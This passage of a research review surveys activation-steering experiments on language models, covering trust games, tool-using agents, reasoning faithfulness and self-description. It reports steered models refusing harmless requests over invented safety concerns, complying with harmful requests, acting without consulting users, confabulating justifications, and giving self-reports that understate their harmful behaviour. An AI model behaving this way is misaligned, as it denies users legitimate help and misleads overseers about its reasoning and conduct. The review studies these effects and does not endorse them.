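As steering strength increased, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving in every game. But the model sent less money in the Trust Game, and its choices became less forgiving in a game where it picks a partner and a game about punishment. In the punishment game, the other player has taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15.

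The model's written answers explain its choices in the Trust Game. Under strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and proposed sending a small amount, around $30, as a careful first step. Without steering, it more often sympathized with the other player's difficulties and mentioned the investment's possible returns. The judge rated the careful answers as highly forgiving, and arguably they were. A person can forgive a business partner and still risk less money next time, so the amount sent reflects willingness to take risks as well as forgiveness. This reasoning doesn't apply to the punishment game, where forgiving the other player only requires keeping the $5, and Sun and Zhang's explanation covers only the Trust Game.

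Scoring only the text would have made the forgiveness vector look like a complete success. This is a serious problem for studies that rely on a judge model, because here the judge's score was wrong about the direction of the change in behavior, not just its size.

The difference between acting and talking matters more for some traits than others. A judge can assess hyperbole from text alone, because being hyperbolic means writing hyperbole, but forgiveness, caution and self-interest also depend on what the model chooses to do. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* scored traits from text alone and found that the traits steering strengthened most in one model included being hyperbolic, impolite and rigid about protocol. These traits are easy to notice in prose, so the ranking may partly reflect how easily a judge detects each trait, as well as how easily steering produces it.

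The obvious remedy is to record the decision separately from the prose, which is how Sun and Zhang found the problem. But they still relied on one model, GPT-4.1-mini, to select the answers used to build the vector, rate the steered answers and extract the decisions from them.

### Carrying altruism from one game to another

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B's decision by the probabilities it assigned to possible amounts as the next token, so the model could not write anything kind or selfish first.

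Their steering vector came from pairs of Dictator Game prompts that differed in a single word, such as "generous" or "selfish". They used a sparse autoencoder to find components of the activations that differed in the same direction across nine wordings of the prompts. They then combined the differences in about 650 of these components into the vector and applied it to prompts that mentioned neither trait.

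The vector changed decisions in games that weren't used to build it. As the investor in the Trust Game, the model put in 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when steered toward generosity and 2.8 percent when steered toward selfishness. Its contributions to a shared pot in the Public Goods Game moved the same way. To check that the vector wasn't just making the model give larger numbers, Zhang and colleagues also tried it on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, and the answers hardly changed. This control is useful but small. If the model was already nearly certain of an answer, a moderate push toward other numbers would not have changed it.

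The trait looks more like a concern for fairness than altruism. In the Ultimatum Game, an altruist should accept even a small offer, because rejecting it hurts the other player. But steering toward generosity raised the smallest offer the model would accept. In the Dictator Game, stronger steering moved the model toward an equal split rather than toward giving everything away.

The prompts used to build the vector may explain this. The model gave away 46.4 percent with a neutral prompt, 49.1 percent when the prompt called it generous, and 22.1 percent when the prompt called it selfish. Calling the model generous barely changed how much it gave, so the vector probably captures the difference between selfish behavior and the model's usual, nearly even split.

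Zhang and colleagues also tested which components affected the allocation. They used the logit lens to list the words each component promotes, then sorted the components with a handmade dictionary. Some promoted words about dividing money, such as "split", "equal", "zero" and "minimal", and others promoted emotional words, such as "hate", "sad" and "fun". When the researchers swapped component values between the generous and selfish prompts, the money-dividing components changed the allocation substantially and the emotional ones had little effect. So a warmer or colder tone did not cause the change in allocation. However, a component that promotes "zero" might also directly promote the answer "0", which would be a fairly shallow way to make a model selfish.

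Researchers have shifted models' risk preferences as well as their altruism. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gave steered models a choice between a safe option and a risky one and varied the size of the risky reward. With stronger steering toward risk, the model needed a smaller reward to choose the risky option half the time. The change was gradual and leveled off at extreme strengths. But as with trait scores, a simple bias toward one answer would produce the same smooth curve.

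### Choices in everyday situations

Dividing money is a narrow test of character. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, covered far more ground. They chose 20 patterns of behavior from five psychological questionnaires, including keeping things organized, taking financial risks, giving in to pressure and flattering people for personal gain. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 3,200 scenarios, 40 for each pattern in each of four kinds of task:

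- In first-person choices, the model decides what it would do in a situation.
- In everyday advice, it tells a user what to do about an ordinary matter.
- In task advice, it recommends a way to handle a piece of work.
- In task execution, it chooses how to handle some material and then does the work.

Every scenario offers two reasonable options. In a first-person scenario for the organization pattern, thirty spice jars sit jumbled in a cabinet. The model can leave them and rummage for what it needs, or throw out the duplicates and arrange the rest alphabetically. In a task-execution scenario for the same pattern, the model receives raw notes from a meeting about a database failure. It can work through them in their original order or sort them into labeled sections.

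Claude wrote a separate set of situations for making the vectors. For each situation, it wrote two opposite actions and a reason someone might find each one attractive. Liu and colleagues ran the target model on this text and took the difference in average activations between the two sides of the pattern, using only the reasons. In the transfer experiments, all these vectors came from first-person situations.

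The tests covered seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The target option was always the looser or riskier one, and without steering the models chose it 21.3 percent of the time. Steering toward it raised the rate to 82.7 percent, and steering away lowered it to 9.6 percent. Only about one answer in a thousand was too garbled to count.

The effect carried over to the other kinds of task. The gap between steering toward the option and steering away from it was 79.6 percentage points for first-person choices, 71.6 for everyday advice, 73.8 for task advice and 67.4 for task execution. Some loss is unsurprising, because even without steering, a model's profile across the 20 patterns differed between kinds of task, with an average correlation of 0.76.

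Liu and colleagues also tested random vectors on Llama-3.1-8B as a control. These produced an average gap of 9.1 points, compared with 77.9 for the steering vectors in the same test, and in most cases they changed nothing. So adding a vector of the right size is not enough to change these choices.

Two features of the scenarios weaken this result. First, the options include reasons as well as actions. The untidy spice option, for example, praises the "lived-in chaos" of the cabinet. A vector taken from similar reasons might make the model prefer an option for its wording. Second, the looser or riskier option was always labeled A, so a vector that only favored the letter A would have done well in all four kinds of task. A preference for A seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the text used to make the vectors had no lettered options.

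These objections apply less to the task-execution scenarios, because the model has to do the task after choosing an approach. When steered toward organization, Llama-3.1-8B sorted the meeting notes into sections such as a timeline, a root cause and action items. When steered away from it, the model worked from the notes as they were. A bias toward the letter A would not by itself produce a differently organized document, although announcing a plan would encourage the model to follow it.

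### The same choice for a different reason

A steered model may make the intended choice without showing the intended trait. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by building a second vector for each pattern. The first, the "reason vector", came from activations on the reasons, and the second, the "action vector", came from activations on the actions.

In one scenario, six bags of groceries are on the kitchen counter and floor. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B chose to organize them. Both vectors, applied at the same layer and strength, made it leave the groceries in the bags. With the reason vector, the model wrote that this felt "more spontaneous and flexible" and that it liked to grab ingredients as it cooked. With the action vector, it wrote that it was "not really in the mood to unpack everything" and that digging through the bags later was no big deal.

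Liu and colleagues wanted to instill a preference for improvising, but the action vector produced something closer to laziness. They call this trait drift and say it happens because an action can fit several motives. Both an improviser and a lazy person might leave groceries in their bags, so activations on the action alone can reflect either motive, as well as the tone people usually use to describe the action. The reason for leaving the groceries there narrows down the motive more than the action does.

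The reason and action vectors for the same pattern were quite different. Their average cosine across the 20 patterns was 0.37, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. For organization, a sparse autoencoder linked the reason vector to a component that is active on text about improvising, and the action vector to one that is active on phrases such as "I don't care".

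In another scenario, the model comments on a professor's paper while hoping for a recommendation letter. The reason vector for insincerity made it praise the paper and remark that it had the professor "right where I want them". The action vector made it choose honest feedback and then write "You're the best professor in the world". A count of choices would record that answer as sincere, even though the model only stated the choice and then flattered the professor.

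These examples may show only that the reason vector is better at producing the vocabulary of improvisation, and no better at instilling a preference for it. Liu and colleagues illustrate drift with cases from five patterns and don't say how often it happens. In the sample answers, the model states its choice before explaining it, so the explanation may have had no influence on the choice. It is also unsurprising that a vector taken from written reasons makes a model write similar reasons.

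Experimenters could separate the two traits by testing the model in situations where they lead to different choices. For example, when keeping one's options open takes more work than settling on a plan, an improviser would do the extra work and a lazy person would not. If the reason vector made the model choose the flexible but laborious option and the action vector didn't, the vectors would differ in their effect on the model's behavior, not only on its explanations.

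*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives some evidence that good vectors capture more than the wording of their source text. It compared vectors from different source activations on three models and four families of steering tasks, with everything else about the steering held fixed. The source mattered a lot. The best vectors came from the point where the model was about to produce the behavior, and whether the behavior had already appeared in the text did not explain which vectors worked. But a vector that reliably produces a behavior may still do so for the wrong reason, as in the groceries example.

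### Different vectors, same behavior

Liu and colleagues tested whether each vector controls only its own trait by applying vectors to Llama-3.1-8B in scenarios written for other traits. If it did, the sincerity vector, for example, would have little effect on the model's decisions about spice jars. Vectors nearly perpendicular to the matching vector still produced an average gap of 42.8 points, more than half the matching vector's gap and far more than random vectors produced.

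So a large part of the effect doesn't depend on having the right trait, possibly because different motives can lead to the same option. In a scenario about 200 scattered recipes, the organization vector made the model leave them where they were because collecting them would be more structure than cooking needs. The sensation-seeking vector also made it leave them, but because hunting for a recipe would be a thrill.

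The vectors may instead have shared a general push toward the looser option, or toward the letter A. If choices followed the traits closely, two vectors that pointed in somewhat opposite directions should have pushed the model toward opposite options. Only two of eight such pairs did. This fits a shared push better than it fits 20 separate traits.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found a similar overlap in an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools. The agent, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap steered it on five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a simple statistical model to distinguish prompts that call for the trait from those that discourage it, then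 converted that model's weights into a steering vector.

In 50 scenarios, the unsteered agent mostly asked for help. Steering with the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 cut its questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The steered agent acted differently, since it ran code and searched the web when it would otherwise have waited for an answer.

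But the vectors for eagerness and deference also made the agent act more and ask less. The vectors differed most clearly in which tools the agent used. The table gives each tool's share of all calls, with each vector at a strength that worked for it.

| Vector | Ask the user | Search the web | Run code | Read or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Autonomy | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% |
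| Eagerness to use tools | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% |
| Deference | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change whether the agent acts on its own or turns to the user. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.086, so steering in different directions led to much the same behavior.

The deference result shows that a vector's effect can differ greatly from what its name suggests. Steering toward deference made the agent consult the user less. This is partly due to how deference was measured. Yap's prompts treated deference as taking instructions literally and not challenging them, but the test counted an agent as deferential only if it asked the user something. An agent that simply carried out its instructions would therefore fit the prompts' description of deference but not be counted as deferential by the test.

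The evidence for a single tendency is also weaker for persistence and risk than for the other three traits. Yap counted the agent as autonomous whenever it asked the user nothing, even if it did nothing else. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, about 1.3 standard deviations each, but they mostly stopped the agent from asking questions without leading it to do anything else instead. Under one setting of the risk vector, the agent called no tools in 70 percent of scenarios, which is closer to a breakdown than to independence. Autonomy and deference also came from the same count, one being the reverse of the other, so they had to move in opposite directions. Yap compared the steered agent with an unsteered one but not with one steered by random vectors.

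Another of Yap's results suggests that the autonomy vector affects how the agent processes the task. Adding the vector only while the agent was reading the prompt cut its questions from 1.04 to 0.24 per scenario, while adding it only during writing had no detectable effect. If the vector worked by making words like "search" and "execute" more likely throughout the answer, adding it during writing should have had an effect. The vector could still have directly influenced the first word of the answer, because the model predicts that word from the end of the prompt.

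### One preference vector under six personas

Steering can also change a model's choices without giving it any particular trait. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B a choice of two tasks to complete. The tasks ranged from math problems and stories to requests for help with fraud. They used the model's choices to score how much it favored each task, then fitted a vector that predicts these scores from the model's activations.

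They added this vector to the description of one task in the prompt and subtracted it from the description of the other, rather than adding it at every token, as is usual. The model chose the first task about 1 percent of the time at the most negative strength and about 99 percent at the most positive. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

This is some of the clearest evidence that steering can change choices other than by changing vocabulary. The researchers added the vector only where the model read the task descriptions, not where it wrote its answer. They also ran every pair of tasks in both orders. The same vector made the model favor whichever task they added it to, so it can't have worked by making one word or letter more likely. Later layers must have carried its effect from the description to the decision.

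Gilg and colleagues then instructed the model to play six different characters, including a mathematician who dislikes anything without a definite answer, a slacker who avoids effort, a contrarian and a sadist. The vector came from the model's default assistant character, but it shifted the choices of all six. On average, it moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5 percent to about 95 percent.

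The vector might make the model follow its character instructions more closely, but the sadist's choices count against this. His instructions say that constructive tasks disgust him, yet he chose harmless tasks over harmful ones when the researchers added the vector to the harmless ones. Gilg and colleagues don't rule out that the vector makes a task more noticeable to the model instead of more attractive.

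Steering a model that is playing a sadist into choosing a harmless task makes that task more appealing but leaves the character unchanged. When the researchers instead used the vector in open-ended conversation, without tying it to one of two options, its effect on the model's character depended on the character the model was already playing. It appeared to make the sadist more cruel and the contrarian more contrary. It did not make the default assistant measurably more evil, although it raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent.

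The direction of steering could also change the reason for a behavior without changing the behavior much. With strong negative steering, the assistant refused harmless requests and cited safety concerns it had made up, while with strong positive steering, it refused some because it considered the work beneath it. Counting refusals alone would not have distinguished the anxious assistant from the arrogant one.

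These results come mainly from one model. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a vector built the same way predicted choices well, but steering with it produced no comparable change. The vector from Qwen's default assistant also failed to predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic (correlation −0.10). The same preference vector may therefore work across characters created by prompting but not across those created by training.

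## Does steering change a model's reasoning?

Steering can change how a model reasons, but the written reasoning does not reliably show whether it has. When a vector directly changes a decision, the model usually justifies the new decision with invented facts or weak reasons. Emotion vectors seem to depend more on the reasoning, since their effect on choices often weakens or disappears when the model answers without reasoning first.

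### Three readings of the same text

Suppose a model steered with a caution vector turns down an investment after writing a paragraph about the danger of losing everything. The vector may have made the model consider that danger, which led it to decline. It may instead have made the model decline, and the paragraph only justified the decision. Or the model might have declined anyway, and the vector only added worried language. The paragraph could be the same in all three cases, so experimenters have to intervene to tell them apart.

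| Intervention | If the reasons lead to the decision | If the decision comes first | If only the text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare decisions with and without the vector | They differ | They differ | They match |
| Keep the vector on but skip the reasoning | The effect on the decision shrinks or disappears | The effect remains | There is no effect in either case |
| Copy the steered reasoning into an unsteered run | The decision changes | The decision may change, since a justification can persuade | The decision stays the same |
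| Change a fact that the steered reasoning cites | The decision changes with it | The decision stays, and the model finds another reason | The decision responds as it would without steering |

Skipping the reasoning while the vector stays on is a better way to test whether the reasoning drives the decision or only justifies it afterward. Copying the reasoning is not enough by itself, because a justification written after the fact can be as persuasive as a real reason. Both effects can also occur together, since a vector might tilt the decision early and the arguments that follow might then strengthen it.

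### Decisions that come before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models have already decided, before they think, to call a tool such as a weather lookup or to respond without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call and BFCL, two benchmarks that mix requests an available tool can handle with requests that no available tool can.

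A simple classifier trained on the residual stream just before the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would call a tool. For both models and both benchmarks, it ranked a random case with a tool call above a random case without one more than 90 percent of the time. Its predictions got worse about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning, then recovered. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

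This doesn't yet show that the model had decided. The prompt contains both the request and the list of tools, so a classifier could do well just by detecting whether a suitable tool was available. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore built a steering vector from the same activations by contrasting responses that called a tool with responses that did not. They added or subtracted this vector while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response, using 100 new cases for addition and 100 for subtraction.

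At the highest strengths, steering toward a tool call changed 21 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and steering away changed 11 to 58 percent. A vector for true versus false statements, taken from an unrelated logic task, changed no decisions, so not every meaningful vector of similar size has this effect.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered and unsteered reasoning and put each pair in one of six categories. No changed decision fell into the category for pairs with no meaningful difference. The table shows the number of changed decisions that both judges put in the same category, totaled across both steered models and both benchmarks.

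| Steered reasoning | Toward a tool call | Away from a tool call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues fluently for the new action, with no visible conflict | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| Invents facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 | 112 |
| Notes an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Wavers between actions | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Hedges and rechecks much more | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| All changed decisions | 161 | 88 | 249 |

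The steered model fluently reached a new action in only about 10 percent of these cases. In a more typical example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, then reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

Fluent reasoning appeared almost only when the model was steered away from a tool call, probably because of the task. When the unsteered model has declined to use a tool, there is often no suitable one or some information is missing, so making a call would require it to invent or ignore something. Declining a call requires only a plausible concern; when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, for example, the steered model cited the missing state and requested more details instead of searching. The 10 percent figure therefore reflects these tool-use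 problems as much as steering in general.

The judges also knew which response was steered, and this may have made them more likely to find fault with it. They disagreed on about 30 percent of the changed decisions, though often the choice was between similar categories, such as inventing support and dismissing an obstacle.

Some cases are consistent with steering changing only the text. When asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, Qwen made the same tool call with and without steering. But the steered reasoning was more than three times as long and full of doubts about whether the tool accepted states.

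Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can settle on an action before they deliberate in text. But Qwen was much harder to steer with its thinking mode off. On When2Call, the vector for calling a tool changed 62 percent of decisions with thinking and 29 percent without it, while the reverse vector changed 49 percent with thinking and 18 percent without it. If the reasoning only justified a settled decision, skipping it should not have weakened the effect. However, a model that thinks also writes many more tokens under the vector's influence, so the longer exposure may matter more than the content of the reasoning.

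### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar experiment on five small Gemma and Qwen models without special training in reasoning. The models thought step by step before answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The researchers built a vector from activations just before the reasoning began and used it to push the models from correct answers toward wrong ones. This vector changed more answers than random vectors of the same length.

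They expected two patterns in the steered reasoning. In the first, which they call confabulation, the model makes up a premise that supports the wrong answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In the second, non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged that same statement implausible.

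In cases of non-entailment, the answer changed while the text still supported the old one, which is evidence against the view that the model's reasons lead to its decision. But Cox and colleagues kept the vector on while the model wrote its final answer, so the vector could have directly made "Yes" or "No" more likely at that point without changing any earlier decision. They acknowledge this and suggest switching the vector off before the final answer.

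They also argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because the model has to choose a falsehood that fits the answer. Their data support this only in part. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, the judge model labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. But 108, more than half the sample, looked like damaged reasoning, with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

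### Removing, replacing and moving the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in unsteered responses with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting misleading reasoning changed 52 to 78 percent of answers on the anachronism task. A model can evidently have an answer before it reasons and still abandon it when the reasoning supports a different one. Repeating both interventions on steered responses would show how much a steered model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes.

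In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) came closer to that test by steering reasoning models toward emotions. They built their vectors from emotional and neutral texts and gave the models choices from behavioral economics, such as whether to take a sure payment or a gamble. In their main experiments, they applied the vector during both the thinking and the answer. When they limited it to the thinking, Qwen3-4B's choices shifted in broadly the same way. The vector therefore can't have worked mainly by making certain words more likely in the answer.

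Many of the effects also seemed to require thinking. Anger vectors tended to make models assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment when thinking was on. With thinking off, the shift weakened, disappeared or reversed in some models. Tak and colleagues describe steering without thinking as largely cosmetic on many tasks.

A steered model's reasoning can include considerations that fit the emotion. Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Without steering, it wrote about interest rates. With a strong fear vector, it wrote that it was shaking, corrected itself, and asked what would happen if it couldn't get the money tomorrow. A frightened person might take the money now for that reason. But the model also misread the question as asking which option was worse, so the vector disrupted its reasoning as well as changing the considerations it raised.

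These results favor the view that the reasons lead to the decision, but they don't isolate the effect of the written words. When the model writes its answer, it can also use the activations stored from its earlier thinking, which are still affected by the steering vector. To isolate the words, an experimenter would have to copy the text into a fresh run with no steering.

Researchers have already tested whether reasoning text carries a bias, using hints instead of steering vectors. *Thought Branches* (2025) gave a reasoning model exam questions with a note that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. It then copied part of the model's reasoning into the same question without the note, so any remaining shift toward the wrong answer must come from the copied reasoning. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applied the method to medical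 questions, cutting the reasoning every four sentences and generating the answer 30 times from each cut. It looked only at reasoning that never mentioned the misleading cue, because a bias can be spread across many small steps without appearing openly in any of them. A steering vector might bias reasoning in the same way, without any single sentence revealing it.

Text can have a much stronger effect than a steering vector. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze. When they combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave the action that fit the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 percent, and its original action for that prompt 13 to 17 percent. Adding one sentence in favor of the model's second choice usually made that choice its first. Even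 when the model was at least 95 percent sure of its original action, it switched 62.5 percent of the time.

Steering had almost no effect by comparison. The researchers added a vector for a particular action to the last twelve or so reasoning tokens before the model had to answer, and it produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Most steering experiments apply the vector throughout the response, but when Cox and colleagues did this with the same model, they also found almost no effect beyond that of random vectors. They suggest that models trained to reason rely more on what they have written.

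That can't be true of every reasoning model and every vector, given the results for tool use and emotions. *TrustMI* (2026) reports another exception. It steers how much a model trusts its user, and the model then writes its reasoning without steering. Raising the steering strength still made Qwen3.5-9B refuse fewer harmful tasks. The reasoning did reduce the loss of competence. Strong steering in the opposite direction lowered scores on harmless tasks by 14.6 points without reasoning, but by only 5.0 points with it.

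Moving text around also assumes that the model uses what it reads. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found a direction that influences whether a model uses a written step to work out its answer. Steering could make the model follow an incorrect step and so get the answer wrong. A steering vector could therefore change a decision by changing which reasons the model uses, even if the text stayed the same.

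### Steering reasoning personas paragraph by paragraph

An experimenter can also try to steer a model's reasoning rather than its decision. Earlier work did this with vectors for habits such as backtracking and testing examples. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) used the persona-vector method to build eight "reasoning personas" based on the stages of human problem solving. The interpreter restates the problem, the analyst identifies its structure, the planner outlines an approach and the solver carries it out. The explorer tries alternatives, the verifier checks results, the monitor tracks progress and the arbiter commits to an answer.

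The researchers measured how strongly each vector matched a model's activations throughout its responses to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. They call this changing pattern a polylogue. They then used a regression to find which personas, at which points in the response, were associated with correct answers. In one DeepSeek model, activity of the interpreter persona was associated with correct answers when it occurred in the opening paragraph, but with wrong answers when it occurred later.

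For each model, they took the five strongest links of this kind and added or subtracted each link's vector in the matching paragraphs. On 504 new questions, accuracy rose from 63.3 to 64.1 percent in Qwen2.5-14B, from 62.3 to 64.5 percent in the DeepSeek model and from 44.4 to 48.8 percent in Llama-3.1-Nemotron. It fell from 53.0 to 38.5 percent in Phi-4-reasoning.

The gains amount to about 4, 11 and 22 questions, and Herrmann and colleagues report no significance tests. Chance could easily explain the smaller gains, but Phi-4-reasoning's loss of about 73 questions is too large to be chance. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that steering may have damaged the model's fluency or activated personas at the wrong time. Another possibility is that steering made the reasoning longer, so that some responses reached the 3,072-token limit before giving an answer.

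It is also unclear whether the personas mattered. Random vectors predicted correct answers about as well as the persona vectors, and the researchers did not test steering with random vectors. The largest gain, in the Nemotron model, came from steering at what appears to be its last layer, so the steering may have worked only by changing word choice, like the math vector that favored "To".

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found a much larger improvement with a vector that sounds purely lexical. It came from a sparse-autoencoder component that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Steering a DeepSeek reasoning model with this vector raised its accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. This was a far larger gain than randomly chosen components produced.

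This is good evidence of a change in reasoning, because the model has to find the right combination to solve a Countdown problem and can't get there by justifying a guess. The steered model also checked its work more and set more subgoals. Kim and colleagues estimate that such habits account for a little over a fifth of the improvement. They call the rest a direct effect, but this only means that their counts of a few habits don't explain it, so it could still depend on what the model wrote.

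Steering a single token can be enough to change a model's reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered only the first generated token, and this could start step-by-step reasoning even when the prompt discouraged it. Steering toward correct reasoning has been less successful. In *ChainSearch* (2026), vectors meant to do this changed many outcomes, improving results on some problems and worsening them on others.

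### What a fluent justification shows

If a steered model can write a coherent argument for its new decision, that is some evidence that steering did not simply break the model. The argument's coherence doesn't show that it produced the decision, because a model with only a bias toward one action might explain itself just as fluently as a model with a disposition.

Clumsy justifications don't rule out a disposition either. A reckless driver who makes up an excuse for speeding is still reckless. Most of the clumsy examples also come from vectors for a single decision, such as whether to call a tool, so they provide little evidence about vectors for character traits.

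A more informative test is how the decision responds to the facts. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B toward fear, it gambled less overall, but still did so more often as the odds and payoffs improved. Very strong steering weakened this sensitivity. A frightened but sensible person would behave like the moderately steered model, although a fixed push toward the safe answer could produce the same pattern.

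A test that changes the facts in the model's stated reason would be harder to pass by accident. When the model declined to search for a salon, its stated reason was that the user hadn't named the state. If that was why it didn't search, adding "California" to the request should make it search. If it gave a new objection instead, the vector had probably blocked the search first and the model had produced a reason afterward.

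## Does a steered model's description of itself match what it does?

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that tended to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had turned up one component of the model's activations and changed nothing else. Later experiments used traits that can affect behavior, such as a taste for risk, and measured how the same steering vector changed both the model's description of itself and its behavior. Usually one changed much more than the other. The best evidence of models correctly describing their own altered behavior comes from models that researchers trained on that behavior rather than steered.

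### A model that called itself a bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the component by using a sparse autoencoder to split activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet into about 34 million "features". It was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in Greek, Russian and Korean, and more weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

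The researchers steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its usual maximum, whatever the prompt. This differs slightly from adding a fixed vector, because the amount they add at each token depends on how active the feature already is. In their example, the model started to identify itself as the bridge.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced the public demo, gives more examples. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably answer that it looked like the bridge. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reports asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

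The feature does not represent anything about the model itself. When a user asks the model what it looks like, it has to name something, and steering makes the Golden Gate Bridge far more likely than any other object, as it does when the user asks about pelicans or money. The model's claim to be the bridge may therefore be another effect of this bias. The claim was also wrong about the model's behavior, which an accurate description would have identified as repeatedly bringing up the bridge.

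Still, the model did more than repeat a name. It worked the bridge into a first-person account of its appearance and a plan for spending money. Anthropic stresses that nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge, which is true of the method, but the output could still resemble play-acting, and a handful of examples is too few to tell. A better test needs a trait that could show up in behavior, and it needs to measure that behavior separately from the model's description of itself.

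### Self-report without steering

Models describe themselves poorly even without steering. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models behaved in nine evaluations, testing three of the models both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, and how this varies by exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.04.

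Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was just as high, at 0.28. It was higher still, at 0.35, when they used the other models' answers about themselves. The only reliable effect of asking about the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models' estimates of their own rates were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic AI agent.

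So a model's ordinary self-description is mostly a general, favorable account of AI assistants. A steered model may therefore describe itself wrongly even if steering broke nothing. It is more useful to check whether the model's self-description changes when its behavior does.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compares self-descriptions with behavior in twelve models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using prompts rather than steering. Each model was prompted to be either agreeable or self-controlled, then given personality questionnaires and two behavioral tasks. In the first task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again after a user states the opposite opinion. Switching sides counts as sycophancy. In the second, the Columbia Card Task, the model is told that most of 32 cards earn money and a few lose it,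 and it chooses how many to turn over.

Han and colleagues then tested how well each score revealed whether a persona was in the prompt. A questionnaire score one standard deviation higher on agreeableness multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by 37 to 81, depending on the wording of the prompt. A sycophancy score one standard deviation higher multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.4, so it barely helped identify the persona. The self-control persona was likewise easy to detect from the questionnaire but not from the number of cards.

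The tasks may be poor measures of these traits. An agreeable assistant could still keep its moral opinions, and the expected link between agreeableness and sycophancy comes from studies of people. Some evidence also suggests that larger models are more consistent. Without a trait persona, the largest Qwen model's self-reports predicted its behavior in the direction found in human studies 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Results for most of the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

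A prompt that contains words such as "kind" and "cooperative" also lets a model answer a questionnaire by matching those words to the items, which it can't do in a card game. Steering removes the words from the input and lets an experimenter apply exactly the same intervention to the questionnaire and the game.

### Nine vectors for risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues did this for risk-taking. They built steering vectors with nine methods and tested them on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B). The methods fall into four families, based on the source of the vector: instructions for a particular game, the model's own decisions in the game with no text about risk, descriptions of a person as a risk-taker, and Big Five profiles of a person that never mention risk.

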